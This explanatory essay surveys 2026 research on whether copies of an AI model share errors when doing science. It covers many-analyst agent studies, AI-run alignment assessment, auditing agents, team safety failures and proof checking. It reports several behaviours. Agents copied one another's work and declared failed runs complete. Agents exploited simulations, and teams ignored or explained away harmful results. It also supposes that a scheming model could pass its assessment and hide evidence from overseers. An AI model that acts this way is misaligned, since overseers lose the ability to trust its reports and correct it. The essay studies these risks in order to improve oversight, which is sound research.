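Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, followed Menkveld's design with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. The agents tested six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund between 2015 and 2024. They worked in isolation because some agents in trial runs had found and copied others' work.

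Disagreement among the agents often came from a single choice. On trading volume, agents who measured it in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1 per cent a year, while those who counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6 per cent. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose. This choice accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the estimates. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but no more than 0.25 among agents who had made the same choice, so the 150 analyses gave little more than two distinct answers.

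All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data, and none used the relative-change method that 58 per cent of the human teams had chosen. The instructions may partly explain this, because they specified an average change per year, which suggests a trend line. But with 150 agents, even an uncommon choice should have appeared. If each agent had independently had a 5 per cent chance of choosing the relative-change method, all 150 would have missed it only about once in 2,200 experiments.

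The choice of model mattered on all six hypotheses. To measure market efficiency, 87 per cent of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which tests whether one price change helps to predict the next. All 50 Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare price swings over short and long periods. Someone who ran only Opus would have seen no sign that a reasonable alternative existed. In a further check, 34 of 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

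After the first round, the agents received written reviews from other AI agents, and 42 per cent then changed a measure. These changes did not move the agents towards a common answer, so the spread of their estimates stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had been using autocorrelation, 71 per cent switched to variance ratios, the measure used in those reports. Where agents converged on a measure in this way, the spread of their estimates fell by 80 to 99 per cent.

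The volume results suggest that the agents were imitating the reports rather than weighing the arguments. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87 per cent switched to counting shares, while 68 per cent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. As in an information cascade, the agents' agreement after reading the top reports added little evidence about which method was best.

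### Why varied methods can share an error

Copies mostly did the same thing in the studies of ideas but different things in the studies of analyses. Part of this contrast comes from how finely the researchers classified the work. Two analyses can differ on dozens of the 174 choices in the immigration study and still both be regressions on the same survey. A classification into eight or eleven broad families would probably group them together.

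Even a long list of choices can miss some of the variety. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs did not fit the list of choices prepared for them, and that one unlisted choice changed a conclusion.

The setting also matters. The teams in Anthropic's two experiments could see which methods were scoring well and had good reason to adopt them. The analysts worked alone and had no score to improve. When Gao and Xiao's analysts saw highly rated reports, they converged too.

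Neither kind of study measures whether the copies' errors are independent. Suppose 20 analysts estimate an effect, and each analyst's error has two parts. One part comes from the analyst's own choices and has a standard deviation of 3. The other comes from something they all share, such as a flaw in the survey or an assumption built into the model's weights.

| Standard deviation of the shared part | Typical scatter among the analysts | Error correlation | Effective number of votes |
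|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.5 |

The scatter is the same in both rows because a shared error does not affect it. The 20 analysts may use 20 different methods in either case, and a reader could not tell from their reports which row describes them. Similarly, the agents' broad agreement with the human teams on immigration does not rule out a shared error, because both groups analysed the same survey.

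Researchers can measure how models' errors correlate on test questions because the correct answers are known, but nobody knows the true effect of immigration on public opinion. Researchers could instead create artificial data with an effect of known size, give it to many copies of a model, and calculate the error in each run. They could then check whether copies that chose different methods still erred in the same direction.

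## Whether AI researchers can catch one another's errors

Giving copies of a model artificial data with a known effect would show whether they err together. Nobody can build such a test for some questions, which may include whether a new AI system is safe to release. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI researchers could give a convincing but badly wrong answer to that question even if none of them meant to deceive.

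### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer that uses each generation of AI agents to study the next. Many copies of the current agent and some human researchers run experiments on its successor. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer releases the successor, which then helps assess the generation after it.

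Researchers cannot measure scheming directly, because they cannot safely put a capable system where it could do serious harm to see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the real system. People are bad at these judgements, and agents trained on human approval can learn to make the same mistakes.

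Readers can also make mistakes when they combine the papers, even if each paper's stated uncertainty is accurate. Suppose ten reassuring papers all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and in that case the papers would have looked just as reassuring about a scheming system, then together they can lower the odds of scheming by at most a factor of ten, however many there are. Ten independent papers that each halved the odds would lower them by a factor of about a thousand.

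Readers can easily see when two papers use the same technique, but other connections are harder to find. Three papers can depend on one another even if no two of them do, as with the panels of three judges whose errors had no pairwise correlation. The connections can also change suddenly. If many papers rely on agents lacking some ability, they all fail together when a new agent gains it. Picking out a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the result would depend on the judgement of whoever picked them.

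### Would later work correct the mistake?

Human scientists have often recovered from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this kind of correction usually works where hypotheses are easy to test. They think alignment research cannot rely on it, because a mistake might come to light through the release of a dangerous system.

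The best-supported claim in the argument is that shared weights lead to correlated errors. Copies of a model often make the same mistakes on test questions, and mixing model families has helped only slightly. It is less certain that AI-written research is more correlated than human research. The paper presents this only as a possibility, and the many-analyst studies cannot settle it because they compared methods and estimates rather than errors.

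Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI research to be harder to see, partly because agents make mistakes that people would not. An agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers could learn to check for that mistake, since it is easy to spot for anyone who looks. Training on human approval is more worrying. If people reward work that looks right to them, training removes only the errors they notice, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would not help much.

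The claim about feedback is strongest for a system that could do irreversible harm. A weaker system's misbehaviour would be a warning, and the paper notes that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. If capabilities grew in small enough steps, people might be able to recover and learn from the first serious failure. But a scheming system that had passed its assessment would help write the next assessment, so it could hide the evidence of the mistake. Correction may also be too slow, since AI developers release new models every few months and biologists took 33 years to correct their count of human chromosomes.

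### What favours the copies

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) calls replication among AI systems built on the same architecture "not an independent test but an echo", and contrasts it with human research, where errors are supposedly "largely uncorrelated". The history of speed-of-light measurements and the launch interceptor programs make that contrast hard to accept. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human reviewers share biases.

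Human checking is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which peer reviewers found a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in manuscripts. In a 2018 study, researchers requested the data and code behind 204 *Science* papers but reproduced the findings of only about one in four. In mathematical physics, a gap in the 2010 proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a widely used result, went unnoticed for thirteen years.

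Copies of a model have some advantages as critics. A new instance with no memory of the work has no reputation to lose if a result fails, unlike a scientist who has publicly backed it. Singer and Garzino Demo add that prolonged disagreement strains human teams but uses little more than computing time in a group of AI agents. Researchers can also hide the expected answer from an agent more easily than from a colleague who goes to the same conferences, at least when the answer is too new to be in the training data.

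Agents can replicate studies cheaply enough to do so routinely, while people seldom repeat published studies. Suppose two copies of a model each wrongly accept 10 per cent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The second copy then catches only 18 per cent of the first one's mistakes. But if it checks every claim, it catches far more mistakes than an independent checker that would catch 90 per cent of them but examines only one claim in a hundred. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 project in which an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them.

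This is a good argument for using copies as a first check, but a weaker one for trusting work that passes, because third and fourth copies will tend to miss the same errors as the second. Agents without careers can also have incentives of a sort if training rewards them for appearing to succeed. In a test of 97 scientific workflows, three-quarters of the failed runs in one agent system still ended with a message that the work was complete.

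### Three ways to make agents differ

Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to vary the members of an AI team. The easiest is to change how a model samples its answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely pieces of text. If two continuations have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, doubling the temperature from its standard value changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. The team will try the second continuation more often, but the first remains more likely, so a majority vote would still choose it.

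The second way is to assign perspectives through prompts. One agent might analyse a social crisis as an economist, looking at incentives and markets, and another as a political theorist, looking at power and precedent. The third is to vary what Singer and Garzino Demo call the agents' constitution, by using models with different training data or a different architecture. They expect this to make the agents' errors differ most. Since nearly all leading language models share one basic design, the small gains from mixing current model families are weak evidence of what a truly different architecture would add.

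They do not think a single model can check itself by playing devil's advocate, because its criticism draws on the same learned probabilities as its original answer. If its training data lacked information about a particular chemical interaction, its self-criticism will generally lack that information too. For similar reasons, they do not count a "mixture of experts" as a diverse team. This common design sends each piece of text through a few of a model's many components, but the developer trains all the components together towards one objective.

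This seems to be in some tension with their claim that agents with assigned perspectives can gain the benefits of diversity while sharing one underlying model. The two claims are compatible if the first two methods mainly help models find ideas. A prompt to think like an economist can lead a model to an idea it would otherwise have missed, which can then be tested, but the prompt cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Self-criticism can still catch slips, since it is often easier to notice a mistake in a finished argument than to avoid it while writing.

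### Agents as auditors

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents find false claims in AI-written research. Their system saves every step of a project, including its code, data and reasoning. They took 50 claims from the system's work on classifying variable stars, altered 25 of them to exaggerate the results, and asked an auditing agent to find the false ones. They repeated the test with five different selections of claims.

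The auditor's F1 score combines the share of false claims it found with the share of its accusations that were correct. A perfect auditor would score 1, and one that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.67. The best auditor scored 0.965 when it could consult the project's records, but when it had only the claims, it scored 0.268 and missed most of the false ones.

The organization of the records also mattered. Auditors did less well on the work of two other AI research systems, whose records were harder to search. In one case, a report had dropped a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

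Queen and colleagues also planted errors in a research paper and gave eight people an hour to find them. The four who had an auditing agent found 3.5 of the planted errors on average, compared with 0.25 for the four who had only the paper and its code. The groups were tiny, and the group with the agent also had the project's saved records, so the agent may not explain the whole difference. Of that group's 33 findings, 19 matched none of the planted errors, though some may have been real problems. In one session, the agent withdrew its accusation after a reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure.

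An auditor of this kind checks whether a report agrees with the records behind it. If the original experiment rested on a false assumption, the report would still match the records, and the claim would pass. Queen and colleagues say that their scores do not measure scientific correctness. Such audits can still uncover serious faults. One audit traced suspicious results to the round in which an agent had downloaded the test data, and the team restarted the research from an earlier saved state.

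Models seem to be worse at judging the quality of research than at checking its consistency. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that models favour their own outputs. A model with that preference would be a poor judge of whether a paper by a copy of itself should replace a better paper by a person. They also cite a study in which agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

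### When nobody checks the whole

A team can also let an error through because each member leaves it to someone else to catch. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked single agents and teams of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

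The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to 1,000 dollars a patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of 1,445 dollars. The agents had to decide which goal to give up.

Teams gave up more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The gap did not grow steadily with capability on every task, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

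Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole. When they noticed harmful results, they were more likely to ignore them, explain them away or treat them as somebody else's job. Shared weights cannot explain the difference, because the single agent had the same weights as the agents in teams.

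Review by separate agents, fellow programmers or the manager did not reliably help on the sepsis task. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not fix the problem, nor did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for it. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code.

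This was a conflict between two goals, not a test of finding false claims, so it applies only indirectly to research. But a long paper produced by separate agents for the data, the analysis and the writing has the same weakness, so someone has to be responsible for checking whether the conclusion follows from the whole. Giving one agent that job does not protect against a mistake built into the weights the agents share, because that agent would make it too.

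### What a proof checker settles

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, describing progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one, and the other two relied on a related construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

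The withdrawals are a small example of several papers resting on one mistake. They might have been counted as three separate results, but the same error undermined all of them. Because the dependence was explicit, OpenAI could trace the error from one manuscript to the next and publish an explanation with each withdrawal. An assumption that none of the manuscripts stated would have been much harder to trace. The error came to light within a day of publication, though the speed alone does not show whether outside readers or OpenAI's own checks caught it.

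The journalist Alex Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI warned in its notes that some results had been checked more than others, and that some without formal proofs might contain errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that a person needs three working days to review a paper of the kind their agents wrote. At that rate, one mathematician would need more than eight years to review all 722 manuscripts.

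Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, will not accept a proof as complete if a sign error breaks one of its steps. This holds even if the proof's author and every reviewer share the same misconception, because the program only applies the rules of logic. An outside check like this is therefore more valuable than another reviewer with the same low error rate, who might share the misconception.

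As with the Navier–Stokes proof, somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true only because no such numbers exist. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a real case from the theory of gases, in which Lean accepted a statement that held trivially because its class of functions contained only the zero function. A human reviewer noticed the problem. In one large run of AI agents in 2026, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed without a real proof because of a flaw in a definition.

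Comparing a formal statement with the intended claim is a much smaller job than checking the proof, since the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. But the comparison requires judgement, so correlated errors can return here. If one copy of a model misunderstands a claim and writes the wrong formal statement, another copy may misread the claim in the same way and approve the statement.

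### When the check is an experiment

Outside mathematics, checking a claim usually requires an experiment, which is slow and expensive. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI is making hypotheses very easy to generate, while testing them remains expensive. Computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but someone has to make the materials to test the predictions. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, and one estimate is 2.6 billion dollars.

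Simulations and existing data can reduce the need for experiments but cannot eliminate it. A simulation contains its builders' assumptions, and agents are good at finding solutions that score well in it but don't work in reality. Hospital records can show that two things occur together, but establishing that one causes the other takes further assumptions or an experiment. Researchers therefore have to choose which few hypotheses to test. If copies of one model make that choice, they may never run the experiment that would expose a mistaken belief they share.

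### Separate groups, blind repeats and human readers

Because outside checks are scarce, researchers have proposed ways to organize AI research so that the remaining checks share fewer sources of error. The table compares four of these proposals.

| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated groups running one model | Those that spread when groups copy an early result | Those built into the weights or into shared data and tools |
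| Blind replication | Those caused by steering towards an expected answer | Those in any method or material the second study reuses |
| Reviewers from another model family | Some that are peculiar to one family | Those that the families have in common |
| Human review | Those that people recognize and models do not | Those that people also overlook |

Singer and Garzino Demo suggest that separate groups of agents publish finished results to a common database, and that another group, which has not seen how the first one worked, try to replicate them. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. The reviewers would record their judgements before seeing anyone else's. A record of which model did what would help readers identify correlated errors. These are proposals, not test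 results, but the analysts' convergence after reading top-rated reports suggests that it matters whether reviewers judge before or after seeing others' work.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a working example with about ten thousand AI researchers. Groups of agents called labs compete for computing time by submitting proposals. Some agents are skeptics, who propose replications and never exchange messages with the researchers they check. Labs don't lose any of their computing budget for negative results.

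One lab reported a small gain from training a language model by enlarging a smaller trained one. Another lab then rebuilt the experiment, including the training text, and counted the computing used to train the small model in the total. It found a gain more than twice as large, equivalent to reaching the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing. Several labs tested the claim without communicating and did not all reach the same answer.

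That disagreement is more informative than quick agreement, because it shows that the labs were not just repeating the first result. It does not show which lab is right, and no outsider has reviewed the papers yet. The labs were also not fully isolated. An agent found another lab's experiment on their shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited its results. Asaria and colleagues conclude that rules about who may exchange messages do not cover everything the labs share.

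Human review is slow, but even a mediocre human reviewer can be worth having. Suppose again that an AI reviewer wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false claims. If the second reviewer is a copy with an error correlation of 0.8, both accept 8.2 per cent. A person who catches only 30 per cent of the first reviewer's mistakes reduces this to 7 per cent. A different model with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.42, the figure for different models on one multiple-choice test, reduces it to 4.8 per cent. But if training on human approval has made most of the remaining errors hard for people to spot, and the person catches only 10 per cent of them, the AI and the person both accept 9 per cent of false claims, so the copy is the better second reviewer.

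Gusev and Bernal Neira propose measuring how well agents review by having experts check a random sample of the claims the agents have accepted, publish the error rate and repeat the exercise whenever the models change. If the experts find no errors in a sample of 300, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the accepted claims contain errors they can recognize.

A low average error rate would not settle the problem of the ten safety papers, because one conclusion depends on all of them together. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test, using research projects that people finished after the model's training data ended. Non-experts would work on these problems with agents' help, under different team structures and review methods. Since the answers are known, researchers could count how often each arrangement reaches the right answer and how often it confidently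 settles on a wrong one.
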